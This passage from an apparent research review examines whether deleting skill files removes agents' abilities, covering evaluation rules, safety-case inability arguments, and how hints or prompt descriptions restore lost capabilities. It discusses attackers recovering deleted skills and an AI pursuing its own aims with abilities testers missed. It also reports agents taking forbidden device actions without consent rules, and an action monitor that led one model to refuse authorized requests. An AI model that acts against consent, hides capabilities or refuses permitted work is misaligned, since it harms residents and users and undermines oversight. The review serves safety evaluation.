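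When a maintainer deleted a rule, the share of answers that followed it fell by 27 to 33 percentage points on each of eight models. The drop was only 12 points when the rule duplicated information elsewhere in the skill. It was 58 points when the maintainer replaced the rule with a different one, presumably because models followed the replacement.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested rules that maintainers had added. When the old skill didn't mention the command or path named in the rule, models produced it in about 5% of answers, and adding the rule raised that by 51 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model. When the old skill already mentioned it somewhere, models produced it 61% of the time, and adding the rule raised that by only 8 points. Models therefore seldom supply specific names unprompted, and deleting the file mostly removes them. The general advice around them remains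 available because the model would have given it without the file.

### Rarely written or truly unknown

These results show what models write unprompted, which is narrower than what they can do. Finding an item in none of ten samples is also weak evidence, on its own, that the model never writes it. If a model includes an item in a fraction $p$ of the skills it writes, the chance that ten skills all omit it is $(1-p)^{10}$, or 35% when $p = 0.1$.

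Guo and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6-Luna write thirty more skills for each topic. Items missing from the original ten appeared in only 1.1% of the new ones on average, and items present in all ten appeared in 95.1%, so the sorting is fairly stable. But at a rate of 1.1%, a missing item would still appear about once in a hundred further skills on average, and someone who could test each skill might find the one that works.

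A one-sentence topic also gives the model little information. *SkVM* (2026), a study of how skills carry over between models, notes that a skill may supply knowledge the model lacks or may hold the model to one way of working when it would otherwise improvise. Its example is a skill that tells the model to merge PDF files with a current library instead of an outdated one. A model may know both libraries well and still use the outdated one in all ten of the skills it writes. The instruction would then count as outside the prior, even though a user could recover it after a deletion by asking whether a newer library exists.

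Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found that this kind of steering was the more common use. They compared agents' runs with and without skills and labeled what each skill contributed. In 65.7% of cases the skill steadied the agent's procedure, for instance by giving it a reliable sequence of steps, and in only 4.5% it supplied missing knowledge. This contradicts Guo and colleagues less than it might seem to, because the skills in this study came from agents' own earlier runs and so had little chance of containing anything an agent could not find out. Also, an item outside the prior can be a procedure as easily as a fact.

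An agent can also find specific content by searching its environment. Wang, Zhao and colleagues put four agents in real software repositories with 80 tasks that called for a particular command, file or identifier. With only the skill's name and description, the agents took the required action in 32% to 49% of runs, compared with 58% to 81% with the full, current skill. The command or file was always somewhere in the repository, even when the rule was missing from the skill, so an agent that had never seen the rule could still come across it. The 32% to 49% range is far above the 5% of answers in which models named a command that their skill had never mentioned, though those single-answer tests used different tasks.

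Some skills contain information that is recorded nowhere else. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 260 small tasks that each depended on an arbitrary convention, such as an invented checksum, which only the skill explained. Four models solved none of the tasks without the skill and 72% to 100% with it. In a second test, models had to state exact values from particular research studies, such as the dose of a reagent, and scored 0% without the skill and 61% to 78% with it. The models answered once, without tools or feedback. An agent with internet access might find a published dose, but it could not look up a convention that existed only in the deleted file.

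Network access also mattered in Guo and colleagues' study, where the two GPT models could search the web both when they rewrote skills and when they wrote their own. With search turned off, thirty rewrites lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score on MedCalc-Bench by 7.0 points instead of 4.3. Searching evidently replaced some of the lost content, so the same deletion would probably remove more capability from an offline agent.

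The counts may also be unreliable because they all depend on a language model's judgment of whether two passages mean the same thing. Guo and colleagues had two other models repeat the judgments on 20 tasks. On those tasks, the loss rate for items outside the prior was higher than for shared items by 49.5 points with the original judge, and by 52.5 and 40.7 points with the other two. The original judge also found nothing missing when the "rewritten" skill was an exact copy, and almost nothing preserved when it was a skill for a different task. The main pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's errors, though these comparisons would not reveal a mistake common to all three models.

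### Details that agents overlook

An agent does not always use what is in its skill file. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude writes a sales query that includes test accounts, although the skill says to exclude them. In repository tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on a rule in 88% of the runs in which it had opened the skill and been shown the rule. A smaller open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, did so in 61%.

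Guo and colleagues used their sorting method to reduce this problem. SkillDiff tags every item outside the prior, except headings, and adds a note asking the agent to copy the tagged items into its plan as written. It leaves the expert's wording unchanged. Pass rates on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points on average, and all six agents improved, by 1.1 to 12.6 points. Guo and colleagues did not compare this with random tagging, so part of the improvement may come from telling the agent to follow the skill closely.

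If agents overlook some of an expert's details, the gain from a skill understates how much useful content the file holds. An owner might see a small gain, conclude that the model already knows the material, and delete details that the agent never properly used.

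## Deleting skills that a model no longer needs

People often delete a skill that adds little because removing it looks safe. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, a post about testing skills, recommends checking how the model does without the file. If the base model passes the skill's tests, the skill is probably no longer necessary. According to the post, this is likely to happen mainly to skills that teach a technique. Skills that record how a team likes its work done should last longer, because a better model still wouldn't know the team's preferences.

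The same decision arises in public collections, which hold up to about 100,000 skills used by many different models. In *Beyond Gain*, published in October 2026, Wang and colleagues studied how to find the skills in a collection that a given model doesn't need. They then retire those skills, withdrawing them from that model but leaving them available to others.

### Two ways to get a gain of zero

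Wang and colleagues sort skills by their aided and unaided scores, counting 0.7 or more as high and below 0.4 as low. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 844 public skills.

| State | Aided score | Unaided score | Number of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill works | High | Low | 198 |
| Internalized | High | High | 271 |
| Uncovered | Low | Low | 73 |

Nearly all of the other 302 skills had at least one score between the thresholds.

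The gain is zero both when a model passes every check with and without the skill ($1.0 - 1.0$) and when it fails every check both times ($0 - 0$). In this dataset, 82 skills had two perfect scores and 18 had two scores of zero, so a rule based on the gain must treat all 100 alike. Deleting the 18 might do no immediate harm, but it would record the model as having abilities it lacks, and nobody would know to repair the skills.

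More runs of the same task would make it more certain that the scores with and without the skill are equal, but would not separate the two groups. Wang and colleagues prove that the same problem affects any measure that is zero whenever the two scores match, including the logarithm of their ratio.

They tested a rule from *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that retires a skill if its average effect is smaller than 0.10 in either direction. The original method estimates that effect by giving an agent random selections of its skills and comparing the agent's success with and without each one. Before retiring any skills, it splits those that help on some tasks and hurt on others. The method is meant to improve the agent's performance, so it hardly matters why a skill has no effect.

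Across the 844 skills, the gain rule retired 166 of the 271 internalized ones but also 42 of the 73 uncovered ones. A rule based on the unaided score can't retire an uncovered skill here, because uncovered skills are defined partly by a low unaided score. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues applied each rule to one task and judged the skill's state on another. In 29 such decisions about uncovered skills, the gain rule retired the skill 45% of the time and the unaided-score rule 14%.

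The gain rule is easy to repair by making it consider how well the agent does as well as the difference the file makes. When Wang and colleagues also required a score of at least 0.7 with the skill file, the rule retired only 7% of the uncovered skills in the two-task comparison.

### Software skills that made no difference

In practice, skills often bring no gain. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired 49 public software skills with about 565 tasks in real code repositories. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, attempted the tasks with and without the skills, and automated tests checked its work. For 39 of the 49 skills, the pass rate was the same either way.

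For 24 of those 39 skills, the agent passed every task with or without the skill. For the other 15, it failed some tasks, but its pass rate was the same either way, such as 50% for a build tool called Turborepo and 36.4% for a spreadsheet skill. Han and colleagues think the model already had the knowledge it needed for the first group, and attribute the failures in the second to deeper weaknesses that a skill can't fix.

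For 13 of those 15 skills, however, the agent passed at least 70% of the tasks without the file. Only the spreadsheet skill would count as uncovered under the thresholds in *Beyond Gain*, although a pass rate over tasks is not quite the same as a score over checks.

Deleting all 49 skills would lower the average pass rate only from 91.0% to 89.8%. The largest loss would be on calculating financial risk, where the agent passed all ten tasks with the skill and seven without it. These figures may overstate how much the model already knew, because Han and colleagues did not check that each task required the skill's content.

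Deleting a skill can also change how many tokens an agent uses without changing the result. The agent passed every task with and without a skill on making Python programs resilient to errors, but it used 119,000 tokens per task with the skill and 529,000 without it. Deleting a skill on monitoring networks of services had the opposite effect, reducing usage from 733,000 tokens per task to 133,000.

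In other settings, a skill that shows no gain usually does so because the agent fails the task with or without it. Wang and colleagues ran 83 SkillsBench tasks with skills that a search system picked automatically from a public collection, using two models in two harnesses. The agents failed 77% of the tasks both with and without the skills, and passed 6% in both conditions. An owner who deleted the skills that showed no gain would mostly be deleting files for tasks that the agent couldn't do.

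### Scoring the model without the file

The unaided-score rule relies on $U$, the average share of checks that a model passes without the skill. It retires a skill for a model when

$$U \ge 0.8 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_w\,(A_w - U_w) > 0.1.$$

Here $A_w$ and $U_w$ are the aided and unaided scores of another model, $w$, on the same task. At least one other model must therefore gain more than 0.1 from the skill.

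To apply the rule, Wang and colleagues had a language model from a different family write a task for each skill. Each task stated the goal but left out the knowledge that the skill teaches. If Qwen3.6-27B passed more than half of the checks on a first attempt, the researchers replaced the task, and if the replacement was also too easy, they dropped the skill. The final dataset contains 1,251 of the original 3,000 skills. Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each attempted every task three times without the skill.

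The threshold of 0.8 is deliberately high. Since $U$ is an average, a model that scores 0.8 on ten checks may be missing the same two pieces of the skill every time. Grading errors can also raise the score. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded a sample of borderline cases, it found no support for 9% of the full marks it could assess. Wang and colleagues estimate that these unsupported marks inflate scores near the threshold by about 0.1.

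A model may score well without a skill because it already knows what the skill teaches, or because the task doesn't require that knowledge. The comparison with other models helps filter out tasks of the second kind. Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 0.8 unaided on 424 tasks, but only 52.6% of them passed this check. On the rest, none of the other three models gained more than 0.1 from the skill.

That doesn't make nearly half of the high scores meaningless, because a task also fails the check when all four models already know the skill's content and gain nothing from the file. Wang and colleagues recommend including a weaker model for this reason. When a task fails the check twice, their procedure keeps the skill and gives no verdict, which is a sensible precaution for a library. But an owner who deleted a skill to remove an ability can't treat a missing verdict as evidence that the ability is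 gone, because the model completed most of the task without the file.

The check also works on whole tasks, so some uninformative items get through. One item required a program to avoid a loose data type in the TypeScript language. The skill states this rule, but the model follows it even without the skill. For about 10% of the items meant to test a skill's content, all four models passed in every unaided run.

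The dataset understates how many public skills a model can do without, because the researchers dropped the easiest ones. They wrote new tasks for 115 of the dropped skills, and Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 0.8 without the file on 69.6% of them, compared with 40.4% of the skills they had kept. Weighting the two rates by group size suggests that the model would score that high on about half of all public skills that had a workable task, though some of those scores would only reflect easy tasks.

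### Carrying out the deletions

Wang and colleagues next deleted skills from SkillsBench. To choose which, they wrote a separate test task for each of its 200 skills and reserved the benchmark's own tasks for measuring any harm from the deletions. After they excluded test tasks that gave away part of the answer or failed the check with other models, 59 skills remained. Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 0.8 on the test tasks for 18 of these skills without the skill file.

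They removed those 18 skills from every benchmark task that included them, left the tasks' other skills in place, and reran the tasks. Mean reward over 81 tasks rose by 0.2 points, which is well within noise (95% interval from −2.4 to +2.7). Deleting every skill lowered mean reward by 19.1 points (interval from 11.3 to 27.0), so the benchmark can detect the loss of skills that the model needs.

The result is only weak evidence that the model had internalized the 18 skills. Only 17 of the 81 tasks lost a skill, and the interval allows an average fall of about 11 points on those tasks. If all 200 skills contributed equally to the 19.1 points, deleting any 18, internalized or not, would have lowered the score by only about 1.7 points, too little for this experiment to distinguish from zero. The remaining skills may also have compensated for the deleted ones.

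The benchmark results also did not favor one rule over the other. A version of the gain rule that counted only complete passes deleted 31 skills and lowered the score by 0.6 points, also within noise. For 28 of those 31, no run had passed every check with or without the skill, so both pass rates were zero. The model still averaged 0.555 on the relevant checks without those files and scored higher with them, but counting only complete passes hid that gain.

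A separate calculation gives better support for the unaided score. Wang and colleagues used the score to retire between 19% and 29% of the library for each of three models, and the remaining skills kept 91% to 97% of the benefit the library had provided in other runs. Retiring the same number of skills at random kept only 70% to 80% of the benefit.

The benchmark excludes two tasks because their tests rewarded following the skill's procedure. The test for one, a travel-planning task, checked for calls to functions that came with the skill. An agent could meet ten of the eleven requirements without those functions and still score zero. Such a test makes an ability seem lost when the skill file is deleted, even if the agent can produce nearly the same result another way.

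### A different task or a different model

Whether a model still appears to need a skill depends heavily on the task used to test it. Wang and colleagues measured this with a reliability coefficient, which is 1 when repeated measurements agree perfectly. It was 0.90 for repeated sets of three runs on the same task, but only 0.41 when they changed the task. The gain from the skill was even less stable, with a reliability of 0.15 across tasks. A model may therefore do well without a skill on one task and poorly on another that uses different parts of the file.

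A tester who can do only a limited number of runs should therefore spread them across more tasks rather than repeat the same one. Wang and colleagues estimate that running one task three times misclassifies 16.1% of skills, while running three tasks once each misclassifies 11.4%. Running one task nine times still misclassifies 15.2%. Extra tasks matter most for skills near the threshold, because scores close to 0 or 1 usually change little from task to task.

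The verdict also depends on the model. Any two of the four models disagreed on 14% to 23% of the skills, and 37% of skills received contradictory verdicts from at least two models. Chance accounts for only part of this disagreement, since resampling a single model's runs changed its verdict on 5% to 9% of skills.

The disagreement depends more on the particular match between model and skill, which explained 15% of the variation in unaided scores, than on overall model strength, which explained just 0.4%. For between 19% and 32% of the skills that either rule would retire for one model, another model did well with the file and badly without it. If an owner tests one model and then deletes the file for all of them, some of the others will lose an ability that the tested model kept.

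### Rules that the tests never exercised

Testing an agent without a skill file shows whether it can still do the job, but the file may also have included rules about when not to do it. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) examined twelve skills for controlling devices such as cameras, door locks and heaters in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*. One skill explains how to stream video from a living-room camera and requires current consent from everyone who lives there.

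For each of four models, the researchers deleted these skills clause by clause and kept each deletion if the agent still completed authorized requests, such as streaming when every resident had agreed. At least 94% of the clauses proved unnecessary for each model, and the entire skill was deleted in 31 of the 48 combinations of skill and model.

They then repeated the requests with one condition unmet, for instance after a resident had withdrawn consent. In simulation, agents with the full skills took the forbidden action in 38 of 432 runs, compared with 265 for agents with the reduced skills. The original tests did not reveal this danger because everyone had consented, so the consent rule made no difference.

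Software outside the model can enforce such rules without the skill file. When Zhan and colleagues added a check that inspected each action just before it took effect, it blocked every forbidden action. But GPT-5.6-Sol then completed only 27 of 36 authorized requests, down from 34 with the full skill, mostly because it refused to attempt some of them.

### Whether the agent can ever succeed

Someone maintaining a skill library wants to know whether the model can reliably do the task without the file, but an owner who has deleted a skill for breaking into computer networks needs to know whether the agent can ever succeed without it. The owner's question belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument, which concludes that a system is safe because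 it does not reach certain levels of dangerous capability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a very strong example, that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used".

Three unaided runs are too few to support that claim. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt will fail all three runs 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). At 95% confidence, three failures in three runs only rule out success rates above about 63%. A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%, and the limit would apply only to the task and conditions tested.

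Results vary between runs. In *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), GPT-5.5 ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks five times with the same set of skills. It passed between 26 and 35 tasks in each run, and 48 tasks at least once across the five runs. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) notes that one pass in three tries shows that a solution is recoverable but doesn't show that the next run will succeed.

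Averaging over checks can hide such a success. An unaided score of 0.15 might come from an agent that always completes the same small part of the job, or from one that usually completes none of it and occasionally all of it. A safety tester should therefore record the best complete run as well as the average, and consider whether a person could finish the job from a partial result.

The amount of reasoning the model does also affects the result. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), GPT-6 Luna passed 21.6% of tasks on the τ³ benchmark with skills at the lowest reasoning effort, and 38.9% without skills at the highest. A low-effort test after deleting a skill could easily miss abilities that an attacker would find by raising the reasoning effort.

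A model that fails a task both with and without a skill may still be able to do it with a better skill. *Skill∞* (2026) presents an automated method for improving skills. With the improved skills, an agent passed 30.5% of the time on tasks that it had solved neither alone nor with human-written skills. The model was able to use better instructions, and someone else could write such instructions after the owner deleted the original file.

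*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a system's capabilities. In its example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw in a cybersecurity benchmark, but better methods later raised its success rate dramatically. Testers concerned about misuse need only consider abilities that people can draw out, but an AI system pursuing its own aims might use abilities that testers never found.

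Failed tests can still support a narrower claim, for example that an agent without network access completed none of 20 tasks in 300 attempts at the highest effort. The aided score serves as a control. If the agent fails even with the file, the task or the harness may be broken, and the unaided failures can't show what the deletion did. If it succeeds with the file but fails hundreds of times without it, the deletion has at least made the job much harder.

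The two purposes also need different thresholds. Wang and colleagues require a high unaided score before deleting a skill, because the more serious mistake in library upkeep is deleting one that the model still needs. In a safety case, it is more serious to declare an ability gone when it isn't. If an agent scores 0.5 without the file, someone maintaining the library should keep the skill, and a safety tester should conclude that much of the ability has survived.

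Both kinds of verdict apply only until the base model changes. The share of uncovered skills was 12.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 8.6% for the older Qwen3.6-27B, so an upgrade could bring back the need for a retired file. Retesting is fairly cheap because the tasks and the other models' results can be reused, which Wang and colleagues say saves 61% of the cost of starting from scratch.

For a dangerous skill, the greater risk is that the next model can re-derive the procedure without anyone restoring the folder. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that inability arguments, which claim that a system is not capable of causing unacceptable harm, will lose their central role as models cross dangerous thresholds. Developers would then have to argue that a system will not use its capabilities to cause such harm. If deleting the file no longer removes the capability, the agent's owner would have to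 rely on controls over what it does, such as a check before each action.

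## How much a short hint restores

After an owner deletes a skill file, a user may still remember what the skill was for, or a single instruction from it, and type that into a request. If one sentence restores most of the ability, deleting the file does little to stop anyone who knows that sentence.

The direct test would be to delete a skill, then restore first its name, then its description, then single instructions, measuring the agent's score after each step. No published study seems to have done exactly this, but several have measured how agents perform with part of a skill, and their results give a rough idea of what a hint could do.

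### The name and description

The closest experiment, in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, tested GPT-5.5 with no skill, with only a skill's name and description, and with the full skill. Automatic optimizers had written the skills.

| Benchmark | No skill | Name and description | Full skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 48.3% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 51.2% | 53.5% | 69.8% |
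| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 27.5% | 28.7% | 78.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 88.3% | 86.7% | 96.7% |

On average, the full skill added about 24 points, while the name and description alone added about half a point. This makes sense because the task already specifies the job, and a typical description only repeats it. A user who remembers only that a spreadsheet skill existed can't help much, because a useful hint has to include something from the skill's instructions.

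### Ten tasks where skills helped most

*SkillsBench* includes an audit of the ten tasks where skills raised the pass rate most, from 2.6% to 69.6% on average. Li and colleagues compared logs of runs with and without the skills to find out what made the difference. They linked eight of the tasks to a particular kind of content.

| What the skill supplied | Task | No skill | With skill | Fits in a sentence? |
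|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data source and a quirk in reading it | Flood risk | 1.9% | 68.5% | Usually |
| | Intrusion detection | 0.0% | 81.5% | |
| A rule about the file format | 3D scene structure | 0.0% | 59.3% | Yes |
| A property that a correct solution must have | Protein expression | 11.1% | 77.8% | Often |
| | Earthquake distances | 3.7% | 68.5% | |
| | Factory scheduling | 0.0% | 55.6% | |
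| A script with calibrated default settings | Cache replay | 1.9% | 94.4% | No |
| | Financial filings | 0.0% | 68.5% | |

The last column is a judgment based on the audit's descriptions, because Li and colleagues didn't test the sentences in isolation. They noted that the best skills had very specific descriptions, which helped agents pick the right skill immediately.

The flood-risk task asks the agent to find flood-prone measuring stations from records of river flow. Without the skill, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. The skill named the standard distribution, Log-Pearson Type III. A model that already knows this distribution may need only its name, although the skill also gave the exact function calls and explained the parameters.

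Small errors can decide other tasks too, as the unit error did in the 3d-scan-calc task. In one failed run on earthquake distances, the agent used the right formula and passed seven of eight tests, but it answered 3,562 km instead of 3,878 km because it had the wrong coordinate for a plate boundary. Correcting that one coordinate would have fixed the answer.

The financial-filings skill would be much harder to condense. It included a script and explained where to find hedge funds' official filings, how they are laid out and how to compare quarters. A capable model could probably write a similar script, but it might not choose the same default settings. Those settings may be just a few numbers that would fit in a sentence, but few users would remember them.

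Six of the eight classified tasks seem to have depended largely on something a person could say in a sentence or two. However, all ten tasks are extreme cases, and reading logs gives weaker evidence than removing one item at a time.

### Shortened skills

Researchers who study how to shorten skills start with the full skill, remove text, and check whether the agent does worse. In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 15,107 passages from 90 skills. Only 38.5% were rules for the agent to follow, while 40.7% were background and most of the rest were examples and templates.

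The tool SkillReducer condenses a skill's rules and moves the other material into separate files, which the agent can open when needed. On 600 skills with five tasks each, the average score was 0.684 with no skill, 0.722 with the original skill and 0.742 with the shortened version, whose main text was 39% shorter on average. This is weak evidence about deletion, since the agent could still open the moved text and many of the tasks hardly required a skill.

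A smaller test on 50 skills is more informative. Gao and colleagues compared several ways of shortening a skill to the same length.

| Version of the skill | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.921 |
| SkillReducer | 0.909 |
| Direct compression by a language model | 0.866 |
| Truncated text | 0.791 |
| Predictable words removed | 0.767 |
| Random sentences removed | 0.694 |

In a separate test, also on 50 skills, the agent scored 0.559 with no skill, so even a random selection of sentences probably helped. But for selections of the same length, the choice of text made a large difference. SkillReducer may have had an advantage because its version also let the agent open the moved files.

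After shortening, 14% of the 600 skills scored lower, and Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of those cases to the shortening itself. The usual cause was an example that also served as a rule. If the required output format appears only in an example, a list of the skill's rules will leave it out.

Exceptions are also easy to lose. *SkillZip Pro* (2026) describes a skill used by a content-moderation service. When the researchers shortened it by 71% to 76% without protecting important passages, most of the losses were rules about what not to flag, such as posts by authorized sellers, and about how much evidence a decision required. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* also warns that shortened skills can lose rare operational details. An agent with only a brief hint might catch most forbidden posts but wrongly flag many permitted ones.

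How far a skill can shrink also depends on how much agents have revised it. According to *SkillZip* (2026), skills revised over many rounds contain less background than ordinary ones. Most of their spare text is repeated constraints and overlapping workflows, so a summary that drops whole passages is more likely to lose something useful.

A hint may not have to spell out every step. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks as principles and decision rules, with no checklists or worked examples. GPT-5.5 passed 31.3% of runs with no skill, 58.0% with the principles and 67.3% with the original skills, so the principles gave about three quarters of the original skills' gain. DeepSeek V4-Flash did about as well with the principles (52.0%) as with the originals (50.7%), up from 26.0% with no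 skill.

Adding a worked example to another version raised the pass rate by only about one point. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding about examples, because Xu and Wu required every rewrite to keep the essential content of the original, so any rule an example had implied should have survived in another form. For the same reason, Xu and Wu's principles probably included many specific details and were longer than anything a user would type from memory.

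### The value of a single step

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, divided the instructions of three SkillsBench skills into 9 to 11 blocks each and ran an agent with every combination of blocks, 3,584 versions in all. Every version kept the skill's name, description, scripts and reference files, so the results apply when only the main instructions are lost.

They scored each block by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. If $v(S)$ is the success rate with the set of blocks $S$, the value of block $i$ among $n$ blocks is

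$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the blocks. As with the restored groups of items earlier, this averages the improvement from adding block $i$ over every possible order.

The most valuable blocks connected a situation to an action. One in the factory-scheduling skill had a value of 0.116, or nearly 12 percentage points. Its advice fits in a sentence: keep a job on its original machine, and look for another only if staying would delay the start beyond a set limit. By contrast, a remark in the offer-letter skill about the cause of a problem in Word files had a value of −0.019, close to zero.

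The value of a block as a single hint is $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, the improvement from adding it when all the other blocks are missing. A block with a high Shapley value can still make a poor hint. Suppose that an agent always fails a task unless it has two facts. Each fact has a Shapley value of 0.5, but supplying only one restores nothing. If either fact were enough, each would still have a Shapley value of 0.5, but supplying just one would restore everything.

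Liu and colleagues measured this too, but many blocks tied because, with only three test cases per version, the success rate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They found that the effects of different steps mostly added up, so supplying part of a skill should restore a roughly proportional part of the gain. They also warned that removing one step from a tightly linked workflow can make the whole procedure fail.

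Both patterns may occur in the same skill. In the spreadsheet skill from *What Is a Skill Worth?*, deleting either of two redundant units hardly changed the score, but deleting both clearly lowered it. The top tenth of that skill's units, about five out of 49, accounted for 60% of its estimated value, compared with only 21% for the OfficeQA skill. A few remembered lines would therefore probably restore more of the spreadsheet skill than of the OfficeQA skill.

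### An invented task with four choices

A simple example shows how hints and repeated attempts combine. Suppose that a task depends on four choices, each with two options, and that the agent must get all four right. Without the skill, it guesses each one correctly half the time. If a hint settles $k$ of the choices, the chance of success on one attempt is

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{4-k},$$

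and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is $1 - (1-p)^{20}$.

| Choices settled by the hint | One attempt | At least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | about 72% |
| 1 | 12.5% | about 93% |
| 2 | 25% | more than 99% |
| 3 | 50% | more than 99% |

The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, that the hint is correct and the agent follows it, and that nothing else can go wrong. Like the earlier calculation for expense claims, the last column also assumes that attempts are independent and harmless, and that the agent can reliably check whether it has succeeded.

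An agent that remembers which combinations have failed will do better, finding the right one within 16 attempts. Error messages that identify the wrong choice would speed this up further.

Some of the choices are also probably harder than others. Suppose the agent gets three of them right 95% of the time and the fourth only 5% of the time, so that it succeeds on about 4% of attempts. A hint that gives the three easy choices raises this only to 5%, while a hint that gives the hard one raises it to 86%. This fits the restoration test by Guo and colleagues, in which putting back what the model would not have written recovered more than putting back the rest.

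A hint can be very short and still be hard to guess. The expense-claims skill might include a four-digit approval code, which has 10,000 possible values. Twenty different guesses would find it only 0.2% of the time, but a user who remembers the code can restore it by supplying those four digits.

### Describing knowledge that a model has lost

Hints in a prompt are also a problem for machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model's weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect unlearning can't guarantee that a model will be unable to do something forbidden. Language models can learn a new concept or task from a description in the prompt, so a user can describe the missing knowledge in terms of things the model still knows. The paper calls this "ununlearning".

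One example defines animals by six features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The concept of a zebra still depends on "big" and "striped", so the developer can't remove those features without damaging permitted uses. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

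If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $x$ a question about tigers, the argument is that

$$\hat{M}(\text{description} + x) \approx M(x).$$

The same would be true of a model that had never encountered tigers in training, which is the best result unlearning could achieve. Shumailov and colleagues' more serious example is a model that no longer knows what a bomb is but still knows chemistry. They conclude that developers must also filter what users ask and what models answer. The paper makes this argument without experiments, and prompting alone has sometimes failed to recover knowledge a model was trained to forget.

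The argument applies well to skills that combine things the model already knows. After someone deletes the flood-risk skill, the model can still read data files and fit statistical distributions, abilities that many other jobs depend on. A user can get the model to combine them again by naming the right distribution. It is also less doubtful that the prompt will work, because the skill reached the model only as text in its context window. If a user restores the full text, the agent can do what it did before the deletion.

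The comparison is weaker for arbitrary details. The model can't infer a particular approval code from what it knows about expense claims, so a description can restore the code only by including it, which requires a user who knows the code. Deleting a skill also doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may need no description at all for what it already knows.

Filtering would be difficult in either case. Shumailov and colleagues expect filters to have limits because context can determine whether a request is harmful. A hint about a deleted skill may look even more harmless, since a request to fit a certain distribution or use last month's codes is ordinary office work unless the filter has a record of what the owner deleted.

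## When the deleted item is a tool

A skill's instructions take effect only through what the model does after reading them, whereas a tool does some of the work itself. The model sends a request, a program runs, and the harness returns the result. How much an agent loses when a tool is deleted depends on what the program provided that the model lacks.

Some tools only package steps that the model could write as code. The script in Anthropic's PDF skill, for example, reads a file the agent already has and lists its form fields. Other tools supply something from outside, such as a measurement, a private record or permission to act. Suppose the company in the expense-claims example also has a tool that submits claims under the company's login. Without that tool or another login, an agent that knows every approval code still can't submit a claim.

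A tool like the PDF script computes $f(x)$ from an input $x$ that the agent already has, so any correct program for $f$ can replace it. A tool that reads or changes another system returns $g(x, s)$, where $s$ is the state of that system, such as the contents of a database. Even a model that knows $g$ can't compute the answer without access to $s$.

### Coding with only a terminal

Most of the evidence about packaged steps comes from coding agents. Their harnesses usually provide separate tools for viewing, editing and searching files, although an agent can do nearly all of this with terminal commands.

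In *Lita*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a simple coding agent with an editor, a terminal, a search tool, and two tools for recording its reasoning, called Think and Plan. They compared it with a version that had only the terminal. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in existing software.

| Model | Polyglot, all tools | Polyglot, terminal only | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, terminal only |
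|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 38.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 61.0% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.6% | 73.3% | 35.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 89.5% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.4% | 98.7% | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.5% | 97.8% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 62.6% | 55.2% |

On Polyglot, the three Claude models did slightly better with only the terminal than with all the tools. Dai and colleagues conclude that strong models can manage without the other tools and weaker ones can't. But GPT-5 did as well as the Claude models with all the tools, and its score fell about as much as GPT-4o's with only the terminal, so a model's family seems to matter as well as its strength.

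GPT-5 also needed time to adjust. Without the other tools, it solved 34.2% of the exercises within two test runs, down from 85.1%, but it solved 89.5% when it had 50 turns. A short test after the deletion would have greatly overstated the loss.

On SWE-bench, every model did worse with only the terminal. The two GPT-4.1 models lost about half their successes, while the Claude models lost 7% to 12%. Even the Claude models' loss may not be due to the terminal's limits, since another terminal-only agent, mini-SWE-agent, fixed 67.6% of the bugs with Claude Opus 4, more than Lita did with all its tools. However, mini-SWE-agent's instructions were more specific, and Dai and colleagues argue that they partly encode solutions.

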